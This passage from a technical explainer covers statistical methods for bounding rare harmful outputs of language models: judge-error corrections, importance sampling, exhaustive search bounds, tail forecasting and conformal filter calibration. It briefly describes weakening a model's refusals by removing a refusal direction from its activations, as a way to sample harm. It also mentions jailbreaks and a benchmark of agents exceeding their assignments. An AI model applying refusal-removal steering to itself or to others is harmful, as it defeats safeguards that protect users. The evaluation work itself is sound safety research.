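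The correction is approximate because it describes the variance of an average, while a zero-failure bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. If harm is rare and the correlation is exactly 0.3, the 3,000 prompts can be equivalent to between about 330 and 2,100 independent ones. The low figure applies if all the harm comes from a few templates that each fail 30% of the time, and the high figure if templates that always fail cause 30% of the harm and the rest is spread evenly. So 309 is at least slightly cautious, provided the correlation is right.

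But a test with no harmful responses gives no information about the correlation, because the scores do not vary and Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero. The tester has to take the correlation from earlier tests or guess it. If the true value were 0.6, the effective number of trials would fall from 309 to 163. Counting templates as trials is more cautious. It needs no estimate of the correlation, for the same reason that counting prompts works when each gets many responses, and it gives an upper limit of 3% on the harmful-response rate.

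### When the judge makes mistakes

So far p has been the rate at which the judge finds harm. Now let p be the rate at which careful human reviewers would find it, and let s be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a response that the reviewers would call harmful. If the judge never flags a harmless response, it flags a random response with probability sp. A test with no flags then limits sp to 3/n, so

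p ≤ 3/(ns)

A judge that misses half of the harmful responses raises the limit for 3,000 prompts from 0.1% to 0.2%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to plan searches for faults in AI benchmarks. By its calculation, ruling out a fault rate of 5% takes 59 clean transcripts with a perfect grader and 119 with one that catches half of the faults.

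Judges also flag harmless responses. Call the rate of such false alarms f. The overall flag rate is then r = sp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The tester estimates s and f from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. Harmful responses can be much more common in this set than under D, as long as s and f are the same in both.

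The human check of the judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio-language models, gives realistic values for s and f. The judge flagged 183 of 186 unsafe responses, so s is about 98%, and 43 of 314 safe ones, so f is about 14%. It would therefore flag about 411 of 3,000 responses from a harmless model. If it flagged 420 of another model's 3,000 responses, the formula would give a harm rate of 0.4%. But with only 314 safe responses in the check, f could be from about 10% to 18%, and at 10% the same 420 flags would mean a harm rate of nearly 5%.

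Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval. With m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

When p is small, the term for s almost vanishes, but the term for f does not. Even if the false-alarm rate f is 1%, the tester would need about 38,000 human-labelled harmless responses to estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points. Having people label all 3,000 test responses would take less than a tenth of that work.

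Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. They convert the highest acceptable harm rate ε into a flag rate, f + (s − f)ε, then lower it to allow for uncertainty in r, s and f. A model passes if the judge's flag rate is below this limit. Their main simulation uses a failure threshold of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. At a threshold of 0.1%, the test has almost no power. With s at 90%, f at 1%, 10,000 judged responses and a calibration set of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, a completely harmless model would pass less than one time in ten. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson limits instead.

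Other estimators give narrower intervals. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Those from prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judge's overall average, were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. This method also needs a labelled sample large enough to contain the judge's rare mistakes.

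When harm is rare, the practical solution is to have people check every flag. This removes the false alarms, so only s has to be estimated. The limit after k confirmed harmful responses is then the Clopper–Pearson limit divided by s. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, instead relies less on its judge by counting violations that can be verified mechanically and applying the correction only to the remaining cases.

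### How well anyone knows the sensitivity

If a judge catches 85 of 100 known harmful responses, the best estimate of s is 0.85, but the lower end of its 95% interval is about 0.77. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error for s and 2.5% for the test. The limit after 3,000 responses without a flag is then 3.7/(3,000 × 0.77), or 0.16%. Treating 0.85 as exact would give 0.12%.

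Finding 100 harmful responses is the hard part. Mohl and colleagues note that people would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contained a violation. At a harm rate of 0.1%, that rises to about 100,000. Testers therefore usually collect harmful responses from other sources, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) or weaker models, and the judge may perform differently on those responses.

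*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five kinds of attack. One judge had flagged all of these responses, but people found only 1,437 of them harmful. The accuracy of four other judges varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and often fell to near chance. Because people labelled only flagged responses, the study can't measure how many harmful ones the first judge missed.

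Sensitivity also depends on the kind of harm. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit content such as violence. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violent responses and 40% of dangerous financial advice. A calibration set with equal numbers of each gives s = 0.675 and a limit of 0.15% for 3,000 prompts. If 90% of the harmful responses to D are financial and the rest are violent, the true s is 0.455 and the limit should be 0.22%.

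A tester also cannot assume that a judge's errors will mostly be false alarms. The *SARSteer* judge made 43 false alarms and three misses, but in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. In one configuration, Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about twenty to one.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automatic check on an AI agent that took food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same batch. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the system's language-model judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. However, the developers had not connected the judge's scores to the check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply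 or broke a fixed rule. With s at or near zero, 3/(ns) gives no useful limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent human data, a check that reports no problems gives no information about the true rate. Human data could make a clean result useful by showing that s is well above zero for the whole system, not just for the judge.

### Using the same prompts again

Suppose a developer runs 20 candidate models on the same 3,000 prompts and releases one that gave no harmful responses. Dividing δ by 20, as before, raises the zero-failure limit from 0.1% to ln(400)/3,000, or 0.2%. This keeps the overall chance of error at or below 5%, even if sharing the prompts correlates the models' results.

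This works because the developer chose the 20 models without using the test results. Suppose instead that a model responds harmfully to 30 of the 3,000 prompts, and the developer adds a filter that refuses exactly those 30. A second run on the same prompts finds no harmful responses, but the harm rate on new prompts from D is still about 1%. The calculation behind the 0.1% limit treats the prompts as random draws independent of the model. Here the developer built the filter from the prompts, so the second run would find no harmful responses whatever the harm rate on new ones. Retraining the model may prevent harmful responses to more than those 30 prompts, but the developer would need a fresh sample to check.

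Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to demonstrate the problem. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data. The analyst had used the test set only to confirm which attributes looked promising, not for training.

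One of their arguments can be used to calculate the effect of reusing a test. If the developer learns only b yes-or-no answers from the test, those answers can lead to at most 2ᵇ different models, and the developer can divide δ among them. With ten answers there are 1,024 possible models, and the limit after a clean run of 3,000 prompts is ln(1,024/0.05)/3,000, or 0.33%. The limit is lower if the developer learns only whether each version was completely clean and stops at the first that is. Every answer before the last is then "no", so the versions can be treated as if they had been fixed in advance, and the 0.2% limit applies for 20 of them. A developer who reads the failed prompts learns far too much for either calculation to help.

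Dwork and colleagues also offer an algorithm, Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the test data. If the test result is close to the training result, it reports the training result. Otherwise, it reports the test result with random noise added. In their experiment, it prevented the false 63% result. However, it bounds absolute error, as Hoeffding's inequality does, and keeping that error within 0.1 percentage points would take millions of test prompts.

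### Stopping when the result looks good

Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition among the ways of reusing test data. A tester who wants to claim a limit of 0.1% can stop after 2,995 responses if none are harmful. With one harmful response, the Clopper–Pearson limit falls to 0.1% at about 4,740 responses, with two at about 6,290, and with three at about 7,750. Each of these sample sizes is valid if the tester chooses it in advance. If the tester instead starts with the smallest and moves on to the next whenever the test fails, a model with a harm rate just over 0.1% has four chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 11%.

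Broadwater suggests saving money by sampling until the estimated failure rate stabilises. When harm is rare, the estimate can look stable long before it is accurate. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 61% chance of giving no harmful responses to its first 500 prompts, in which case the estimate stays at zero throughout. A tester who wants to decide during sampling when to stop needs a test that remains valid at any stopping time.

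## Estimating harm that is too rare to count

If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, a tester who samples 10,000 responses will find no harmful ones 99% of the time. The zero-failure bound is then 0.03%, which is 300 times the true rate. The tester would need to sample about a million responses from this one prompt to find even one that is harmful.

Still, 10,000 responses per prompt can reveal harm that a single response misses, as Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B on the StrongREJECT requests. The size of the effect varied widely across the five models they tested:

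| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | After 10,000 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe after one response and very different after 10,000.

Some of these flagged responses may be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a harmless model would still get at least one flag on 63% of the requests. The false-alarm rate was probably much lower for Olmo-3-7B, because the judge flagged nothing on 82% of its requests, which suggests at most about two false alarms per 100,000 responses. The rate could have been higher for the other models.

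### Using the model's own probabilities

Counting treats the model as a black box, as Butler and Finelli treated flight software. But anyone who has a language model's weights can also compute the exact probability that the model would give any particular response. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y to a fixed prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

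π(y) = π(y₁) × π(y₂ | y₁) × π(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

This works even for a response that the model would almost never write. Researchers have used these probabilities in several ways to learn about harm that plain sampling misses:

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The model's weights, a judge and a more harmful copy of the model | An estimate of one prompt's harm probability, q(x) |
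| Search for harmful responses | The model's weights and a judge whose "harmful" label later text cannot reverse | A certain lower bound on q(x) |
| Search of the likeliest responses | Token probabilities and a judge that always gives the same response the same label | Certain lower and upper bounds on q(x) |
| Extreme-value forecasting | q(x) for a few hundred prompts from D | A forecast of the highest q(x) among many more prompts |

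A "certain" bound has no 5% chance of error, because it does not depend on which responses the tester happened to draw. Like every other bound on harm, it depends on how accurately the judge identifies harmful responses.

### Sampling from a more harmful copy

The harm probability of the prompt is the total probability of its harmful responses, those with J(y) = 1:

q = Σ π(y) J(y)

Now take a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful responses more often, and write g(y) for its probability of giving response y. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(y) changes nothing:

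q = Σ g(y) × [π(y) / g(y)] × J(y)

But the sum is now an average over responses from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw k responses from the proposal and compute

q̂ = (1/k) Σ [π(yᵢ) / g(yᵢ)] J(yᵢ)

The ratio π(y)/g(y) is the response's weight. If the proposal produces a harmful response 5,000 times as often as the original model, that response counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful response. As long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original model can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated tests is q.

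Suppose the harmful responses to some prompt take two forms, A and B, with a total probability of 0.01%. A tester could use either of two proposals:

| | Form A | Form B | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.002% | 0.008% | 99.99% |
| Good proposal | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Poor proposal | 50% | 0.01% | 49.99% |

Under the good proposal, both forms have a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 responses will be harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Plain sampling would need about five million responses to be as precise.

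The poor proposal also gives a harmful response half the time, but almost always form A, which has a weight of only 0.00004. In 95% of tests, form B never appears among the 500 responses, and the estimate is about 0.002%, a fifth of the true value. In most of the remaining tests, form B appears once, with a weight of 0.8, and the estimate jumps to 0.16%, which is 16 times the true value. These errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased, but a tester who runs the test once will probably report far too little harm. When form B is missing, the tester can't see the problem from the sample, because about half of the responses are harmful, the harmful ones all have the same weight, and the calculated standard error is again about 4.5% of the estimate.

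Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They also point out that small differences between the models accumulate over a long response, because its weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios at every token. For example, a ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 17,000.

Importance sampling therefore gives an estimate of q but no upper bound on it. Each model's response probabilities add up to 1, so a proposal that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely. If the harmful responses are among those others, the tester is less likely to find them than with plain sampling. The estimate does give a weak lower bound. Because it is never negative and equals q on average, it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high, so the tester can be 95% confident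 that q is more than a twentieth of the estimate.

### How well it works in practice

Angell and colleagues make their proposal distribution by steering the original model. They average the model's internal activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less often. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses but also moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the importance weights more variable.

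They keep the steered model close to the original in two ways. They mix the two models' probabilities at each token, and they generate only the first few tokens with the steered model and the rest with the original. After the switch, the proposal and the original model give each token the same probability, so the weight stops changing. The researchers chose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point using 10% of the requests, then used one proposal for all the requests.

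Estimates from 1,000 steered responses per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 0.01%. This reduction is far smaller than the 10,000-fold one in the two-form example, because real harmful responses take many forms and no steered model covers them all equally well.

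This comparison tests the method only on requests for which plain sampling found at least one harmful response in 10,000. Even for these requests, the benchmark is rough. For example, ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 responses.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on much rarer events, choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish separately, such as whether a particular token appears in the output. They create the proposal by adjusting the model's weights, using a score for how close the model is to producing the event. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need existing examples of the event, which are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion,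 the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the training of the proposal included.

The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, the error for events rarer than one in ten million stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over events. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and harm is much harder to define than the presence of a token.

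*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model and uses no second model. During generation, it moves the sampling budget towards partial responses that look likely to lead to the rare event.

### Adding up harmful responses

A tester who can compute the probability of any response can also find harmful responses one by one and add up their probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible responses as a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token at each branch. The probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Their search extends partial responses that are fairly probable and whose activations in the model are close to a direction associated with harmful answers. When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the search adds its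 probability to a running total and stops extending that response.

The total cannot exceed q, because it counts only harmful responses and counts each one once. This holds even if the harmful direction is wrong, though the search then finds less. The guarantee requires a partial response judged harmful to stay harmful whatever text follows, so it fails if the judge changes its label when the model later corrects itself.

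Nazeri and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on a single prompt at temperature 1.0, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful response, so the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from zero to 5.2%. With the same budget, the search gave a proven lower bound of four in ten million on the probability of harm. For Phi-4 with a different prompt, the lower bound was about two in 100 trillion. If that were the true probability, and users sent Phi-4 that prompt a billion times a day, they would get a harmful response about once in 120 years. In both cases, the judge flagged any response that contained one of three listed terms, so it would also have flagged a refusal that mentioned one.

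The search gives no useful upper bound, because nearly all the probability belongs to responses it never examines. To show that q is at most 1%, a tester would have to find harmless complete responses with a total probability of 99%, but this search looks for harmful ones. The tester also can't examine every response, because there are too many. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses.

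### BEAVER: bounds from both sides

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, search the same tree but always extend the most probable partial response, whether or not it looks harmful. At any moment, the total probability of 1 divides into completed responses that the judge has labelled harmless, completed responses that it has labelled harmful (H), and everything unresolved (U). At worst, all the unresolved responses are harmful, and at best none are, so

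H ≤ q ≤ H + U

The bounds hold no matter when the tester stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search extending one partial response at a time can resolve every response above a chosen probability in fewer steps.

The worked example uses a toy model that answers a request to list files with a computer command. The judge flags a response if it contains certain risky commands, such as the one that deletes files. The search goes through first words in order of probability, starting with the harmless "ls" (60%) and "echo" (15%). It stops after eight steps, when no unresolved response has a probability above 8%. By then it has found three harmless responses with a total probability of 58% and one harmful response with a probability of 9%. The other 33% is unresolved, so q lies between 9% and 42%. If the judge can flag a risky command as soon as it appears, the lower bound rises to 17% and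 the search takes three fewer steps.

Wadhwa and colleagues then tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts designed to get private email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. The method works well when answers are short and predictable. For email addresses, with answers of at most 16 tokens, Qwen3-4B's average harm probability was between 48.3% and 48.7%. For toxic text, with answers of at most 32 tokens, it was between 9% and 32%. Verifying one prompt for toxicity or insecure code took about two minutes.

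BEAVER reportedly identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. The sampling method in this comparison also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it could count only the probabilities of the distinct responses it had drawn. A tester who accepts 95% confidence can get a much tighter bound from ordinary sampling, especially when harm is rare. On the toxicity prompts, giving BEAVER about 50 times as many steps reduced Qwen3-4B's average unresolved probability only from 27% to 18%. The larger search took about 4,070 steps per prompt, enough to generate at least 127 ordinary responses. If all of those were harmless, the zero-failure bound would put the prompt's harmful-response rate at no more than 2.3%, with 95% confidence.

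### From one prompt to many

The harm probability of one prompt is a poor guide to that of the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the models' refusals. For one request, Phi-4's estimated harm probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording.

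The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked by ordinary sampling. They drew 100 responses to each of 100 original requests and to the most harmful rewording of each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

Importance sampling reduces only the term in Miller's variance formula that comes from randomness in the responses, and leaves the variance from the choice of prompts unchanged. A tester therefore needs many prompts from D to estimate the harm rate p, however precisely the tester can measure the harm rate on each prompt.

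Wadhwa and colleagues combine their bounds with random sampling of prompts. Each prompt in their D pairs a request with a system prompt written to encourage the harmful behaviour. They draw 300 prompts per task, call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that its harm probability exceeds 10%, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. For Llama-3.3-70B on insecure code, 155 of the 300 prompts were risky, giving an interval of 46% to 57%.

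Only the lower end of that interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER could not classify 120 of the 300 prompts and counted them as not risky. If all 120 were risky, the share in the sample would be 92%. On the email task, BEAVER classified every prompt for Qwen3-4B, so both ends of the interval, 45% and 57%, are valid bounds.

The same per-prompt bounds can also give a guaranteed range for p. On the email task, they determine Qwen3-4B's average harm probability over the 300 prompts to within half a percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality adds about 8 points on each side to account for the sampling of prompts, so p is between about 40% and 57% with 95% confidence. With an error that large, the method cannot show that p is below a limit like 0.1%.

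### When the prompt is the rare event

Importance sampling can also target rare prompts rather than rare responses. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimate how often a prompt from a specified distribution makes a model choose one particular token, for probabilities as low as one in a billion. Their model always chooses the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. The probability they estimate is a harm rate whose judge only checks whether the model chose that token.

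One of their approaches searches for prompts that produce the token, then weights each one by how likely it was under the original distribution. Another splits each of the model's internal activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different prompts. n prompts therefore provide n² combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original prompts did.

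*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares these approaches on models with one, two and four layers. For the rarest tokens, the prompt search often found no prompt that produced the token, so it gave an estimate of exactly zero. The activation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it assumes the two parts are independent when they may not be. Parulekar and Liu argue that the better choice depends on which error would do more harm. An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place.

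Another limitation of the prompt search for AI developers is that the tester needs a prompt's exact probability under D to weight it. The tester can get this probability when a program generates the prompts with known probabilities, but nobody can compute the probability that a ChatGPT user will type a particular sentence.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast harm among many prompts from measurements on far fewer. They measure q(x), the probability of a harmful response to prompt x, for a few hundred prompts from D. They then look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend the trend. A prompt that never produced harm in an ordinary test still contributes information, because a q(x) of one in a thousand is much more worrying than one in a billion.

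For each prompt they compute a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

which rises with q. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line in ψ when ψ is high. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed:

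ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln q by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above 0.001%. Then −ln q falls from 13.8 to 11.5, so the factor is 0.83. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have a harm probability above 0.007%, and one in 100,000 will have a harm probability above 0.03%.

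To test the method, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest q(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest q(x) among 90,000, 86% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

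Some forecasts were far off. Although 72% were within a factor of ten, the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of more than 1,000. Jones and colleagues note that a fit to only ten prompts is sensitive to which prompts are in the test set. They give no confidence limits, so a developer can't treat the forecast as an upper bound.

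For most of these tests, q(x) was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed almost immediately from the model's token probabilities. That probability leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and checked each for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates for q(x), which would cover more harmful responses with less computation. But using the ten highest estimates for the fit would tend to select ones that are too high by chance.

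Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast without assuming a shape for the tail. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They split their 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. That was a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and contained rewordings of almost all the same requests. The method also can't predict a harm probability above the highest one in the test set, because F(τ) is 1 at and above that value.

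Both forecasts assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could meet this condition by drawing test prompts from past traffic or a small beta test. They acknowledge, though, that users may use a model in new ways as they learn what it can do, and that adversaries may adjust their prompts to its responses. Their experiments include neither kind of change, because the model that played the attacker wrote all its prompts in advance.

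## Conformal risk control: setting a filter to meet a harm target

The methods so far measure a system's current harm rate. If that rate is too high, the developer has to change the system, for example by adding a filter that withholds responses with high risk scores. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing how strict the filter should be so that the expected harm rate stays below a target. The method extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s to put error margins around any model's predictions.

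### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives every response a risk score between 0 and 1. Let λ be the strictness of the filter, which replaces any response scoring at least 1 − λ with a refusal. At λ = 1, the filter replaces every response. A refusal counts as harmless, so the system's harm rate is the probability that a response to a random prompt from D is harmful and passes the filter.

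The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a target α, such as 1%, and finish building the classifier.
2. Draw n new prompts from D, get one response to each, and have the judge label the responses. These labelled examples are the calibration set.
3. For each λ, let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if response i is harmful and passes the filter, and 0 otherwise. Let R̂(λ) be the average of these losses.
4. Use the smallest λ that satisfies

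n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

Here B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for yes-or-no labels. If no λ satisfies the rule, the filter refuses everything.

The term B/(n+1) accounts for the worst possible loss on the next prompt. With yes-or-no labels, the rule becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of harmful calibration responses that pass the filter. With 999 calibration prompts and a 1% target, k can be at most 9.

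If 50 of the 999 responses are harmful, the developer sorts those 50 by risk score and puts the cutoff at the tenth lowest. Nine harmful responses pass and the filter refuses the other 41. The harmless responses don't affect the cutoff, but the filter also refuses any that score above it.

With fewer than 99 prompts, 1/(n + 1) is more than 1%, so only a filter that refuses everything meets the 1% target. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 prompts and a 0.01% target at least 9,999. The judge has to label all of those responses, so low targets require a lot of labeling here too.

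The minimum applies separately to each threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) uses the method on tool calls, the commands an AI agent uses to operate other software. It sets a separate threshold and target for each role that a field in the command can play. A role with fewer than 99 calibration examples cannot meet a 1% target by itself. The method pools the roles it cannot certify individually into one high-risk group.

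### Why the rule works

In the example with 999 calibration prompts, the next prompt brings the total to 1,000. Assuming that at least ten of the 1,000 responses are harmful and no two risk scores are equal, the new response can be harmful and still pass the filter only if it is among the ten harmful responses with the lowest scores. Any other harmful new response would score higher than at least ten harmful calibration responses, which would put it above the cutoff. If the 1,000 examples are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that it is one of the ten is 10/1,000, or 1%.

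The general proof uses the same idea. Let R⁺(λ) be the average loss over all n + 1 examples, including the new one, and let λ⁺ be the smallest λ at which R⁺(λ) ≤ α. The developer can't compute λ⁺ because the new response has no label yet, but can compare it with the λ̂ that the rule selects.

1. The new loss is at most B, so R⁺(λ) is at most n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1). Any λ that satisfies the rule therefore has R⁺(λ) ≤ α, which means that λ̂ is at least as strict as λ⁺.
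2. A stricter filter never increases the loss, so Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ⁺).
3. The value of λ⁺ does not depend on the order of the examples. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ⁺ equals the expected value of R⁺(λ⁺), which is at most α.

The proof requires no assumptions about the language model, the classifier or the shape of D. A useless classifier still gives a valid threshold, but the filter must then refuse most harmless responses along with the harmful ones. For the same reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls the choice of score the most important decision in using conformal prediction.

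The rule also keeps the expected loss close to the target. For independent draws and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), which is 0.8% in the example. This bound assumes that the system's harm rate would exceed the target without a filter. If the harm rate is already 0.1%, the rule will nearly always let every response through.

As with the earlier bounds, "harm" means what the judge labels as harm.

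### An average over calibration sets

The 1% in this guarantee is an average over the next prompt and the draw of the calibration set. A developer who calibrates once gets one filter, whose harm rate can be above the target. Suppose the system's harm rate without a filter is 5%. With 999 calibration prompts, about 46% of calibration sets produce a filter with a harm rate above 1%, and 5% produce one with a rate above about 1.6%. With only 99 prompts, the average is still 1%, but 5% of calibration sets produce a filter with a harm rate above 3%, consistent with the rule of three.

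*Conformal Risk Control* reports the same variation in an experiment on medical images, where the target was to miss no more than 10% of the pixels that belong to a polyp. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images, the average miss rate was 9.87%, just within the target. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits missed more than 10%.

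*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the chosen filter's own harm rate is at most α. This is a PAC bound, like those from counting. An earlier method, risk-controlling prediction sets, also gives such a bound, but only for losses that never rise as the filter gets stricter.

For each candidate threshold, Learn then Test tries to reject the hypothesis that the filter's harm rate is above α. In the version that suits a filter, the developer starts with the strictest threshold and works towards more lenient ones. At each step, the developer calculates the probability of seeing as few harmful responses as were observed, or fewer, if the harm rate were α. If that probability is at most δ, the threshold passes and the developer tries the next one. The developer stops at the first failure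 and uses the last threshold that passed.

The developer can test many thresholds this way without dividing δ among them. An unsafe filter can be chosen only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence wrongly passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The developer must fix the order before anyone looks at the calibration data. For a 1% target at 95% confidence, a threshold that lets no harmful response through can pass with 299 prompts. Dividing δ among 100 thresholds would raise that number to 757.

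The comparison of the two methods below assumes a 1% target and, as before, a 5% harm rate without the filter. The Learn then Test figures use 95% confidence and exact binomial probabilities.

| | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| What is at most 1% | The average harm rate over calibration sets | The chosen filter's harm rate, for 95% of calibration sets |
| Assumption about the examples | Exchangeable | Independent and identically distributed |
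| Fewest prompts for any answer to pass | 99 | 299 |
| Harmful responses that may pass, out of 999 | 9 | 4 |
| Average harm rate of the resulting filters | 1% | 0.5% |

The stronger guarantee leads to more refusals, since the filter has to catch 46 of 50 harmful calibration responses instead of 41. It is still the better choice for a developer who calibrates one filter and then applies it to millions of conversations, because one unlucky calibration set would affect all of them. The average over calibration sets is more informative for someone who recalibrates often, since lucky and unlucky sets then partly cancel out.

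### The cost in refusals

Suppose the model responds harmfully to 5% of prompts and the target is 1%. Each refusal prevents at most one harmful response, so the filter must refuse at least 4% of prompts. In general, whatever the statistical method or the size of the calibration set, the refusal rate must be at least μ − α, where μ is the harm rate without the filter and α is the target.

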